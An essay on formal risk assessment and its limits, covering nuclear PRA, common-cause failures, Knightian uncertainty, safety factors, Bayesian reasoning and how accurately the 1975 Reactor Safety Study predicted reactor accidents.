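# Why risk models do not replace judgment: Goodhart's law, heuristics and the limits of formal risk assessment

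## What is a risk model, and where does judgment enter it?

A risk model is a formal procedure that turns data and assumptions into estimates of how likely harms are and how large they would be. Engineers build them for reactors and spacecraft, banks for their portfolios, and hospitals for their patients. Developers of artificial intelligence now face the choice of whether to build them for their own systems. People use the results to decide which dangers to accept and how much to spend on reducing them.

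People have long disagreed about how far the results should settle those choices. Critics say that probability models leave out things that matter, and that their numbers become less accurate once someone is rewarded for them. The second criticism is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people use it to control behaviour. Defenders answer that the alternative, expert judgment, also has a poor record. Both claims are hard to weigh without some idea of how analysts build a model.

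### Three questions

Most technical work on risk starts from a definition by two American engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answer takes the form of a list. Each line holds a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk is the entire list:

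R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, ..., N

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, later adopted the three questions. Paté-Cornell (2025) still cites the same definition in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*.

Kaplan and Garrick thought the shorter formula many people use, probability times consequence, was misleading. Multiplication makes a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death, and most people would want to know which of the two they were accepting. Kaplan and Garrick instead summarized a risk with a curve showing the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. To draw it, they sorted the scenarios by severity and added up the probabilities, starting with the worst.

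They also argued that risk depends on the observer. They cited a case in Los Angeles in which someone had put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said it was safe to reach inside, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. By this definition, an estimate of risk always depends on what the person making it knows.

### Two backup pumps

Analysts can estimate the risk of common accidents by counting them, but reactor accidents are too rare for that. Siu (2021), in *I Still Have Nightmares About That Class*, a seminar for NRC staff, put the world's operating experience at about 18,700 reactor-years and listed three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Because designs have changed, even that record is a doubtful guide to any one plant. Engineers therefore use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks an accident into component events,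 assigns each a probability and combines them.

Suppose a plant needs cooling water and has two backup pumps in case the normal supply stops. Either pump is enough. An *event tree* starts from the mishap, here the loss of the normal supply, and runs forward in time, forking at each safeguard. The first fork is whether the backup cooling works. If it fails, the next fork is whether the operators find another source of water in time. Each path through the tree is one scenario on Kaplan and Garrick's list.

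A *fault tree* works backwards from a single failure, such as the loss of backup cooling, to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. In this example, backup cooling is lost if pump A and pump B both fail, and pump A fails if its motor burns out, its valve sticks or its power supply drops. Engineers have records of motor and valve failures, even where nobody has a record of a plant losing all its cooling. They use the rules of probability to combine those figures into a probability for the larger failure, which they then enter at the matching fork in the event tree.

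If each pump fails once in every thousand demands, its probability of failure is 0.001. If the failures are independent, the probability that both pumps fail on the same demand is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Independence is an assumption, though, and often a false one. The same technician may have serviced both pumps on the same afternoon and made the same mistake twice, or a burst pipe may flood the room in which both of them stand. Suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that disables the other pump as well. Writing β for that share and p for the failure probability of one pump:

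P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.00005

The answer is now about one in 20,000, fifty times higher than before, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. A third pump of the same make in the same room would barely improve it. The result also moves nearly in step with β:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both pumps fail | Multiple of the independent case |
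|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.000011 | 11 |
| 5% | 0.000051 | 51 |
| 10% | 0.000101 | 101 |

The usual 5% is an estimate based on a few sparse records and someone's interpretation of them. Analysts can't get it from the plant's own log, because double failures are too rare. If the crew tests both pumps together every month, it should expect one pump or the other to fail about once in forty years, and both at once about once in 1,600 years. Analysts therefore pool records from other plants, which means deciding which plants are similar enough to count and whether two failures at one site really had the same cause. Where there are too few records, they ask experts. Apostolakis (2003), who defends the method, names past experience and expert judgment as the main evidence behind the probabilities in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*

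An engineer who reasons that two pumps must be safer than one has also made an assumption about shared causes, without writing it down. The need for such an assumption therefore doesn't simply count against models. Apostolakis remarks that traditional safety methods handle failures from shared causes very poorly, and that the early PRAs showed in numbers how much these failures matter.

### Where judgment enters

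The common-cause share is one choice among many. Siu reminded his audience that the dictionary defines "assessment" as an estimation or judgment of value. Judgment begins before any calculation. Kaplan and Garrick's questions leave open what counts as "wrong" and which consequences to measure, and someone also has to set the scope. A flood study for one riverside plant might stop at the fence or include the whole river basin upstream.

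Then analysts have to list the scenarios. An entry such as "pipe break" already lumps together breaks of every size, and no list is complete. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a last line called "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of, and estimating its probability from the evidence that no such thing has happened yet. This turns the rhetorical objection that the list is incomplete into a question with a numerical answer. But years without a surprise are mostly evidence that surprises are rare, and give little idea of how bad one would be. Garrick later wrote that if he had to single out one criticism of quantitative risk analysis, it would be incompleteness.

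Analysts also have to choose the model's *structure*, because a tree simplifies time. At Fukushima in 2011, according to Siu's timeline, an emergency cooling system started automatically six minutes after the earthquake. Operators took it out of service eleven minutes later because the reactor was cooling faster than their limits allowed. Roughly half an hour after that, the tsunami knocked out the AC power. A tree with a single fork marked "emergency cooling works" cannot easily represent a system that worked, was shut off and then became vital. Analysts handle this by grouping similar sequences and simplifying the timing, and they have to judge how much of this is acceptable for the problem.

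Even good data require judgment. Siu's worked example is the Potomac at Little Falls, near Washington, where the river rose above 14 feet 12 times in 87 years. He began with a deliberately uninformative assumption about how often this happens and revised it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The result was an average of 0.14 major floods a year, with a 90% range from 0.079 to 0.21. Risk data are seldom this clean, yet someone still had to choose what water level counts as a major flood and what to assume before looking at the record. Siu's first analysis also treated every major flood as a catastrophe. With thinner data, the analyst may need a panel of experts. Siu recommends formal procedures for questioning them, in place of what he calls BOGGSAT, a "bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table".

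Finally, people use judgment to set the *threshold* for acceptable risk and to decide on the *use of the result*. No calculation can determine how much risk people ought to tolerate. Kaplan and Garrick said that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a sensible person accepts a risk only for its benefits, and only if no safer option offers the same benefits at reasonable cost. An organisation can also calculate a risk and then do nothing with the result. Apostolakis wrote in 2003 that NASA had no guidelines on which numbers were acceptable for the space shuttle, and had done very little with the estimates it had.

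### Chance, lack of knowledge, and Knight's distinction

The pump calculation involves two kinds of uncertainty: chance in whether a pump starts on a given morning, and ignorance about whether the common-cause share is 1% or 10%. The share presumably has a true value, but nobody has observed enough pumps for long enough to find it. More testing would reduce that ignorance, but it would not make a pump's starting any less random.

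Kaplan and Garrick distinguished *frequency*, the outcome of repeated trials, real or imagined, from *probability*, a measure of someone's state of knowledge. They defined the probability scale by imagining a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you feel that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower, and you can use the same scale for a horse race that will take place only once. An analyst can then state a probability for each possible frequency, such as "we are 90% confident that damage this bad happens no more than once in 10,000 years." The single risk curve becomes a family of curves, whose spread shows the analyst's uncertainty about the frequencies. Aven (2010) similarly distinguishes unknown "chances" from the subjective probabilities that express uncertainty about them.

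Can one always put a number on ignorance? The economist Frank Knight thought not. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) he kept the word "risk" for cases where the odds are measurable, either by calculation, as with dice, or from many similar cases, as with fire insurance. Where the situation is too singular to group with others, he spoke of "uncertainty", and he traced business profit to the bearing of it, since a firm can insure against a measurable risk and book the premium as a cost. (Kaplan and Garrick use the words differently. For them an heir who may receive one million dollars or two faces uncertainty, and no risk, because there is no loss in prospect.)

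This disagreement is about more than vocabulary. Kaplan and Garrick took it as an axiom that any two uncertain statements can be compared for likelihood, and concluded that every such statement has a probability. They called probability "the science of handling the lack of data", so for them a shortage of data was the reason to use it. Someone who follows Knight can grant that an analyst can always produce a number, but deny that a number for a one-off event deserves as much trust as an insurer's table. Siu, who works within Kaplan and Garrick's tradition, acknowledges that the subjective reading of probability makes many people uncomfortable and that there are technical objections to treating all ignorance as a kind of lottery.

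### Heuristics and craft judgment

Some people who decide without a model, or against one, follow a *heuristic*, a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores part of the available information. "Shut the plant down if a backup pump has been out of order for three days" is a heuristic. It ignores the weather, the age of the other pump and the price of electricity. Anyone can write such a rule down and check whether the operators followed it.

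*Craft judgment*, which is harder to define, is a practitioner's skilled assessment, learned by experience and not fully reducible to written rules. The classic account comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) started from the observation that we know things we cannot put into words. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and may even hold a false theory about it. Polanyi argued that we rely on many small details to attend to the whole they make up, and that we lose the whole if we turn our attention to the details, as a batsman misses the ball if he watches his bat.

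Polanyi thought medical diagnosis works the same way. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned at the bedside what those symptoms look like in a patient. He also cited experiments in which psychologists showed people nonsense syllables in brief flashes and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects came to anticipate the shock, but when questioned they named the wrong syllables. Polanyi still thought that breaking a skill into parts can help in training, provided the learner puts the parts together again.

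The historian and philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz applied the idea to scientific research. In *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*, Ravetz (1971) wrote that the scientist "must be an accomplished craftsman" who has served a long apprenticeship and learned how to do things before understanding why they work. He added that nobody can tell solid research from spurious without the same training. If this is true of science in general, it is also true of risk analysis, and the model builder's choice of β is a matter of craft.

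Polanyi's cases show that people can know more than they can put into words, but not that someone who cannot explain a judgment must know something. Cyclists and the subjects of the shock experiments found out at once when they were wrong, whereas an engineer who puts the common-cause share at 5% may go a whole career without learning that the estimate is wrong.

### Three positions

The dispute involves three views about how to use a model's result: that it should determine the decision, that it should inform the decision, and that people should sometimes set it aside. To see how these views differ in the case of the pumps, suppose a regulator will accept a probability of joint failure no higher than one in 50,000. The design passes if the common-cause share is 1% but fails if it is 5%.

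If the model is supposed to decide, comparing its result with the limit settles the matter, so in the pump case whoever picked 5% over 1% has in effect made the decision. A fuller version scores each outcome for how bad it is, weights the scores by their probabilities and picks the option with the best total. The attraction is consistency. Kaplan and Garrick, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, argued that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same risk, whatever their temperaments. But that evidence has to include all their background knowledge, and if Polanyi is right they cannot state all of it. Kaplan and Garrick themselves advised caution about reducing a risk to a single score, because doing so loses so much information.

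Apostolakis wrote that safety decisions are risk-informed and never risk-based, meaning that the calculated result is one input among several. He had good evidence that this input is useful. A traditional review of the space shuttle's auxiliary power units had identified 313 failure scenarios and put 106 of them on a critical list. An early quantitative study then found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or the vehicle, and two of the 20 were missing from the list. But he conceded that no formal method existed for combining such findings with the traditional requirements, and that the process relied on decision-makers' judgment. Someone applying this view to the pumps would ask where the 5% came from before acting on it, and might reasonably end up on either side of the limit.

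People give several reasons for sometimes setting a risk model aside. Funtowicz and Ravetz, in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, argue that traditional problem-solving methods become ineffective when either the uncertainties or the stakes are high, and that everyone with a stake in the issue should then help check the quality of the science, which is different from trusting one expert's instinct. Other people depart from a model because its number has become a target, because a simple rule has worked better, or because a practitioner has noticed something that the model has no variable for. An engineer who takes this view would probably ask for a second pump of a different make in a different room, whatever value of β the analyst had chosen.

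## What can a probability model leave out?

An engineer who wants the second pump in a different room, whatever value of β the analyst picked, is guarding against something the model may have missed. Critics who call such a model incomplete can mean that the analysts didn't list the accident that happens, that they have no data behind one of their probabilities, or that the model itself is wrong. They can also mean that it leaves out things that matter when people accept a risk but aren't probabilities, such as whether those exposed to it agreed. Listing more scenarios would help with the first problem but not the last.

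### Scenarios nobody listed

In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2005) compares a gambler at a roulette table with an explorer entering a jungle. The gambler can work out every probability from the layout of the wheel, while the explorer knows about tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack (a case of Knight's "uncertainty"). The jungle probably also contains dangerous species that nobody has described. Hansson thinks new technologies are more like the jungle, but that risk analysts tend to behave as if they were in the casino. He calls this the "tuxedo syndrome" and warns that it can give people an illusion of control. He still considers fault trees an efficient way to find a system's weak points, but he objects to using them to calculate the overall probability of a major accident, because no method can identify every chain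 of events that might lead to one.

The statistician Leonard Savage put a similar limit on his own theory. His *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) showed that anyone whose choices meet certain standards of consistency acts as if she had a probability for every relevant state of the world. But Savage wrote that it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a *small world*, as Binmore (2017) recounts in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. *Making decisions in large worlds* repeats Savage's explanation that in a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large one you have to cross some bridges when you come to them.

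A world is small if the decision-maker can think through in advance everything she might later learn. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds?* contrasts a manufacturer looking for the can that uses the least tin, who can be sure of having found it, with an aircraft maker designing a flight control system for conditions too complex to list. Two pumps that each start or fail make a small world with four states. A real plant also has technicians, a river and a power grid, and nobody can list all their possible states. Savage never settled how complicated a world has to be before it stops being small, as Binmore notes elsewhere, or how to decide rationally in a large one.

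However, anyone can object to anything by saying that it might carry an unlisted danger. In 1969 *Nature* printed a letter warning that "polywater", supposedly a new form of water, might turn all the natural water on Earth into polywater and end life. Polywater turned out not to exist. Hansson points out that if scientists had heeded the warning, they would not have repeated the experiments and might still not know this.

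Hansson therefore suggests some informal tests for when to take unknown dangers seriously. He asks whether acting is more uncertain than not acting, whether the thing is new, whether its effects could spread without limit in space or time, and whether it disturbs a complex system, such as an ecosystem, that may not recover. A second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might set off some unforeseeable chain of events that ends in nuclear war, but so might the decision not to build it. The unknown dangers of a new species of earthworm that would replace the common one should be taken more seriously, even if biologists have answered every specific worry about it. Hansson offers the tests to support intuition and doesn't claim that they can be used in calculations.

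### A beam with a safety factor of 1.5

Even when a risk model includes a scenario, there may be little evidence for the probability it assigns. Carmakers can collect statistics on the airbags in cars they already sell, but not on a new design. People also change their behavior in response to safety measures. Some drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, doubts that anyone can meaningfully quantify such reactions to an untested product.

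Long before PRA, engineers dealt with gaps like these by adding strength. A *safety factor* is the required ratio of a design's strength to its expected load. The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term comes from an engineering manual of 1858, and in the following decade the German railway engineer Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for metal under tension.

Take a beam with a mean strength of 150 and a mean load of 100, in the same units, which gives it a safety factor of 1.5. Strength varies from beam to beam and load from day to day. If the two vary independently and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the margin between them follows one too, and the beam fails when the margin drops below zero:

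P(failure) = Φ(−(150 − 100) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of strength and load, which measure how widely each varies. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

| Standard deviation of strength and of load | Safety factor | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.0002 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.04 |

Going from 10 to 15 makes failure about 45 times as likely, and an engineer who knows only the safety factor cannot see the difference. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* concludes from such reasoning that no single value of the factor means much, and that the probability of failure should replace it. Thorburn and MacArthur, who are practising engineers, also warn that too much emphasis on safety factors disguises the real risk, since the greatest danger to the public comes from gross errors in design or construction.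 *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* observes that engineers get little feedback, because most structures never collapse and so their real reserves of strength stay unknown.

The probability in the table, however, depends on the shape of the curves far out in the tails, where very large loads meet very weak beams, and test data come mostly from the middle. Hansson notes that the data often cannot distinguish between two standard curves that agree closely in the middle and differ greatly in the tails. In the beam example, the normal curves can be replaced with lognormal ones, which lean slightly to one side, while keeping the same means and standard deviations. With standard deviations of 10, this raises the probability of failure from 0.0002 to 0.0003, which hardly matters. With standard deviations of 5, both curves give a probability below one in 100 billion, but the lognormal result is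 about nine times the normal one. So the safer the design, the more its calculated safety depends on a choice of curve that test data often cannot settle.

Regulators could agree on which curve to use, which would make results comparable without making them correct. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* finds that two about equally justifiable codes can imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude, and it calls for a standard code.

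According to Hansson, engineers use safety factors to allow for five things: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. The beam formula covers only the loads and the materials. The other three are mistakes in the engineers' own understanding or work, and he finds it hard to see how a calculation could allow for the possibility that it is wrong. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic methods and safety factors complement each other. PRA is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, as in the shuttle study in which 20 scenarios accounted for almost all the risk. Safety factors are indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

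This seems right, but we can't tell from a safety factor of 1.5 how much protection it gives against an unknown danger. Extra steel in a beam helps if the load is heavier than expected, but it helps very little if the ground under the beam gives way.

### If the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, tried to bring the analyst's own mistakes into the calculation. They pointed out that a report which puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million has only given the risk on the condition that its argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and read the vertical bar as "given":

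P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a reader is 99% confident in the argument and thinks that, if it fails, the risk is one in a thousand:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The risk is now about 11 in a million, and ten of the 11 come from the chance of a mistake. Refining the original calculation until it gave one in a billion would only lower the total to about ten in a million. A second argument that was equally good and could not fail for the same reasons would help far more. Both would be wrong at the same time only once in 10,000 times, and the total would drop to 1.1 in a million.

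Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, when people feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued that such black holes should evaporate. If they didn't evaporate, they should also be unable to lose their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced harmful ones. If that reasoning failed too, any black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

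Ord and colleagues looked for rough guides to how often careful arguments fail. One statistical estimate is that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get a drug dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know that lives depend on it. An argument can fail because of its theory or because of its model. Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating, while the designers of a 1954 American hydrogen bomb had an adequate theory but left an important reaction out of their model.

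An earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, is a closer comparison. Its safety case included a calculation of about 30 steps that put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The reasoning did contain a flaw. The physicists had taken the survival of the Earth and the stars as evidence of safety, but nobody could have observed a universe in which their own planet had not survived. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

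That outcome shows that the weak term in the formula is the risk if the argument is wrong. A bridge may stand even if the proof that it will is flawed. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea what value this term should take for the Large Hadron Collider, and the total risk changes almost in proportion to it. In the example above, a value of one in 100 gives a total of 101 in a million, and one in 10,000 gives two in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) goes further and bases its upper limit on the collider's risk mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed, which it puts at roughly one in 10 or one in 100. That limit is valid, but it's so high that a judge can learn almost nothing from it about the danger.

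The formula matters most for very small risks. If a report puts the chance of an accident at 10%, a small allowance for error barely changes the result and can either raise or lower it.

### What no probability covers

Even a sound model with accurate numbers can leave out who bears the risk. A town can expose one resident to a 90% chance of death, or 100 residents to a 1% chance each. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has one, so a rule that minimises expected deaths picks the single resident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007) uses this example to show that the rule excludes an ordinary concern for fairness. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve doesn't show who would be harmed either.

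A probability model can include who bears a risk and whether the harm is reversible. Analysts could draw a separate risk curve for each group of people, and score an oil spill that disappears in a year differently from the loss of a species. When a model leaves out either factor, the analysts have usually chosen to omit it.

Consent is harder to include. Throwing a brick at someone from a roof is a different act from throwing one without looking, even if the chance of hitting someone is the same. A modeller might define the outcomes more narrowly, so that "injured without having agreed to the risk" counts as worse than "injured". According to the encyclopedia, this still misses the wrong of imposing the risk itself, which people can object to even when the brick hits nobody. The modeller could include the imposition in every outcome, even the harmless ones, but would then have to decide how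 wrong it is before calculating anything, and the result would only reflect that judgment.

Consent can't be a simple veto, though, or any resident could stop everyone else in town from driving. The encyclopedia suggests accepting a risk to someone if it is part of a fair exchange of risks and benefits that works to that person's advantage. Driving fits this standard when drivers endanger one another and all of them get to drive. A gas terminal next to a poor neighbourhood is less likely to meet it. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, gives liquefied gas facilities as an example of a risk that tends to be imposed on people.

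### The Bayesian reply

Like Kaplan and Garrick, Bayesians treat a probability as a measure of what someone knows. Their answer to most of these complaints starts from the fact that nobody can avoid choosing.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the PRA, lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster. This is the principle of *defence in depth*, which calls for several independent layers of protection whatever the calculated probability of needing them.

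A Bayesian would ask the engineer how likely she thinks a disaster is. Suppose the boats cost $10 million and would save 1,000 people if the ship sank, and the company normally spends up to $10 million to save a life. The boats are then worth their price if the chance of sinking is above one in a thousand. If the PRA puts it at one in 100,000, an engineer who fits them for the sake of the passengers is acting as if the true chance were at least a hundred times higher. That can be reasonable, because the PRA's calculation may be wrong. If it has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the ship would then have a one-in-ten chance of sinking, the formula of Ord and colleagues gives an overall chance just above one in a thousand. Fitting the lifeboats is therefore compatible with Bayesian reasoning, and the example is an argument against treating the PRA's result as the whole of the risk.

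The idea that choices reveal probabilities goes back to Frank Ramsey. In an essay published in 1931, after his death, he proposed working out people's beliefs from their bets. Someone whose bets break the rules of probability is open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. If she gives a pump a 60% chance of failing this year and a 60% chance of not failing, she should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it fails and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.20 and gets $1 back. Savage extended the argument from bets to choices in general.

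Analysts assign probability to unlisted scenarios through a catch-all, such as the "other" line that Kaplan and Garrick proposed. Where data are missing, they start from expert opinion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those before the *Challenger* disaster, argues that there is no alternative to rough and contested probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. A Bayesian would add that an analyst who doesn't write down a probability still relies on one, which colleagues then can't check.

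### Where would the number come from?

The betting argument shows that consistent choices fit some set of probabilities, but not that those probabilities are accurate. Binmore stresses that Savage's theory includes nothing about accuracy. A roulette player who feels lucky can bet consistently and still lose. The argument also requires a person to take either side of any bet on offer, and Binmore wonders whether any financier or industrialist has ever felt bound to do that. An engineer who has not yet decided about the lifeboats also cannot use her decision to find out what she believes.

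In Binmore's reading, Savage expected people to work out their starting probabilities through careful thought. Alice, the decision-maker in this account, imagines each course that events might take, asks what she would believe after it, and adjusts her answers until they are consistent with one another. This procedure needs a list of everything that might happen, so it cannot produce a probability for anything missing from the list.

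The probability of a serious surprise is also hard to estimate from a plant's record. If a plant has run for 40 years without one, an analyst who starts by treating every yearly probability of a surprise as equally plausible will estimate a one in 42 chance for the coming year. Another standard starting assumption for people with no information gives one in 82. Either figure would be far higher than a calculated risk of one in a million. The analyst can lower the estimate by assuming that surprises were very rare to begin with, but then the estimate comes mostly from that assumption rather than from the record.

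A principle going back to Laplace gives each possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. If the possibilities are "something on the list" and "something else", then "something else" gets a probability of one half. Splitting "something else" into natural, technical and human surprises raises its total probability to three quarters. Binmore asks how anyone could be sure of the right list of possibilities while knowing nothing about how likely each one is.

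A catch-all can also justify too much. Reflective Altruism's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises arguments that give a surprising claim a 1% chance without new evidence, then rely on enormous stakes to justify acting on it. That method would have justified a ban on polywater. Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry, that dropping a pencil could end the world. They reply, much as Hansson does about his bridge, that the world seems just as likely to end if you hold on to it. This reply works for pencils, but not for a new microbe or a new kind of reactor, where people disagree about the probability itself.

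Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that the Bayesian ideal ignores the limits of human minds. Nobody can keep a probability for every statement. An engineer questions a few parts of a design at a time and takes the rest for granted. To show how people go back on such assumptions, Hansson describes a man who has checked that a revolver is empty and says he knows it is, but who refuses when someone points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger. A Bayesian can explain the refusal as a response to a tiny probability of a terrible loss, but the man had treated that probability as zero until the gun was pointed at him.

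### Do ranges help?

An analyst who cannot defend a single probability can give a range. Aven and Zio (2011) list several formal methods for this, including *imprecise probability*, which replaces one number with a lower and an upper limit. Binmore illustrates the idea with an urn that holds 10 red balls and 20 others, which are black or white in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is one in three, but the chance of drawing white can only be given as a range, from zero to two in three.

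In the example of the one-in-a-million report, suppose the risk if the argument fails could be anything from zero to one in a hundred. The total risk is then between about one and 101 in a million. If the limit is 200 in a million, the project passes at every value in that range, and nobody needs to argue about the missing number. With a limit of ten in a million, the project could pass or fail, so the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

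The regulator then needs another rule. The most popular, according to Binmore, is to judge each option by the worst value in its range. The decision then depends on the upper limit, which somebody has to choose. For a danger that nobody has listed, that limit could be almost anything, and the rule would forbid nearly everything new. Binmore himself proposes a weighted average of the lower and upper probabilities, but somebody has to choose the weights too. Ranges are therefore more useful for reporting what analysts know than for making decisions.

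Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, writes that the Bayesian approach should in principle account for every uncertainty, but that structural engineers in practice also take other precautions, such as robust design. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, regard safety factors as a method for reaching decisions, not necessarily a definition of what makes a decision right. A Bayesian can accept that and also agree with Hansson about the lifeboats. The two would still disagree about whether the 1% chance of a wrong calculation, and the one-in-ten chance of sinking that goes with it, are estimates of anything.

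## How accurate have risk estimates been?

One way to test risk estimates is to compare them with what happened later. Engineers have been calculating the risks of reactors, spacecraft and chemical plants for about fifty years, but the record to check them against is thin because the accidents people most want to predict rarely happen.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The United States government published the first large probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. Its analysts, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, used event trees and fault trees to estimate how often a commercial reactor's core would melt. No large American plant had yet had a core melt. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, a government safety official, had wondered beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really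 know how?"

Rasmussen's team estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.) Apostolakis puts the team's estimate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Either way, the estimated risk was much higher than nuclear engineers had expected, although the team also found that a core melt would not always be a catastrophe for the public.

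Critics attacked the study at once, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both earlier critics and defenders. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The reviewers could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, because they found mistakes in both directions. Rasmussen's team had handled failures from shared causes poorly, which made the risk look smaller. But it had also borrowed pessimistic assumptions from the regulators and ignored operators' ability to improvise, as the crew at Browns Ferry in Alabama did during a fire in 1975, which made the risk look larger. The reviewers also found some of the statistics wrong, and complained that outsiders could barely follow a calculation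 from start to finish.

Industry consultants disputed part of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst just under four times too low. It agrees with Lewis that the error bars were too narrow, and puts the factor at 13. Another industry report, which *WASH-1400* (1981) cites, accepted only that the bounds were "perhaps understated". The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and, in a passage that WISE International quotes, said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable.

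The study did much better at identifying what was likely to go wrong. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small leaks, human error and *transients* (disturbances such as a pump stopping) contributed a large part of the risk. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulatory staff had not adjusted their priorities to match. Six months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the core melted. The accident combined all three causes, and the team's warning about them would have been just as useful if the figure of one in 20,000 had been ten times too low. But the team had no good way to calculate the operators' part in such an accident. In 2003, Apostolakis still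 listed crew actions that make an accident worse among the things that PRA handles badly.

### Counting damaged cores

There have since been enough accidents for a rough check on the calculated frequencies. The expected number of accidents is the yearly frequency multiplied by the reactor-years of operation. By the end of 2021 the world's power reactors had run for about 19,000 reactor-years, so at one in 10,000 there should have been:

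19,000 × 0.0001 = 1.9 accidents

The observed number depends on what counts as an accident. Siu's list had three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors gives five. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten by including every event that damaged a core and treating Fukushima as one event. The last two columns show the probability that chance alone would produce at least the observed number of accidents, assuming accidents are independent.

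| What is counted | Number | Observed frequency | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if it is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three best-known accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,300 | 30% | 7% |
| Reactors that melted in them | 5 | 1 in 3,800 | 4% | 0.3% |
| All events with core damage | 10 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.003% | below 0.0001% |

A true rate of one in 10,000 is quite compatible with the narrowest count but almost impossible given the widest. The middle row makes the record look worse than it is, because one tsunami caused three of the five meltdowns. Published estimates differ for the same reasons. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds three to five events where the calculations implied about one, and Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years.

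Defenders of the calculations object that the comparison mixes different types of plant. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no American analyst had modelled. This is a fair defence of the 1975 figure, but it doesn't support applying a similar figure to the whole world.

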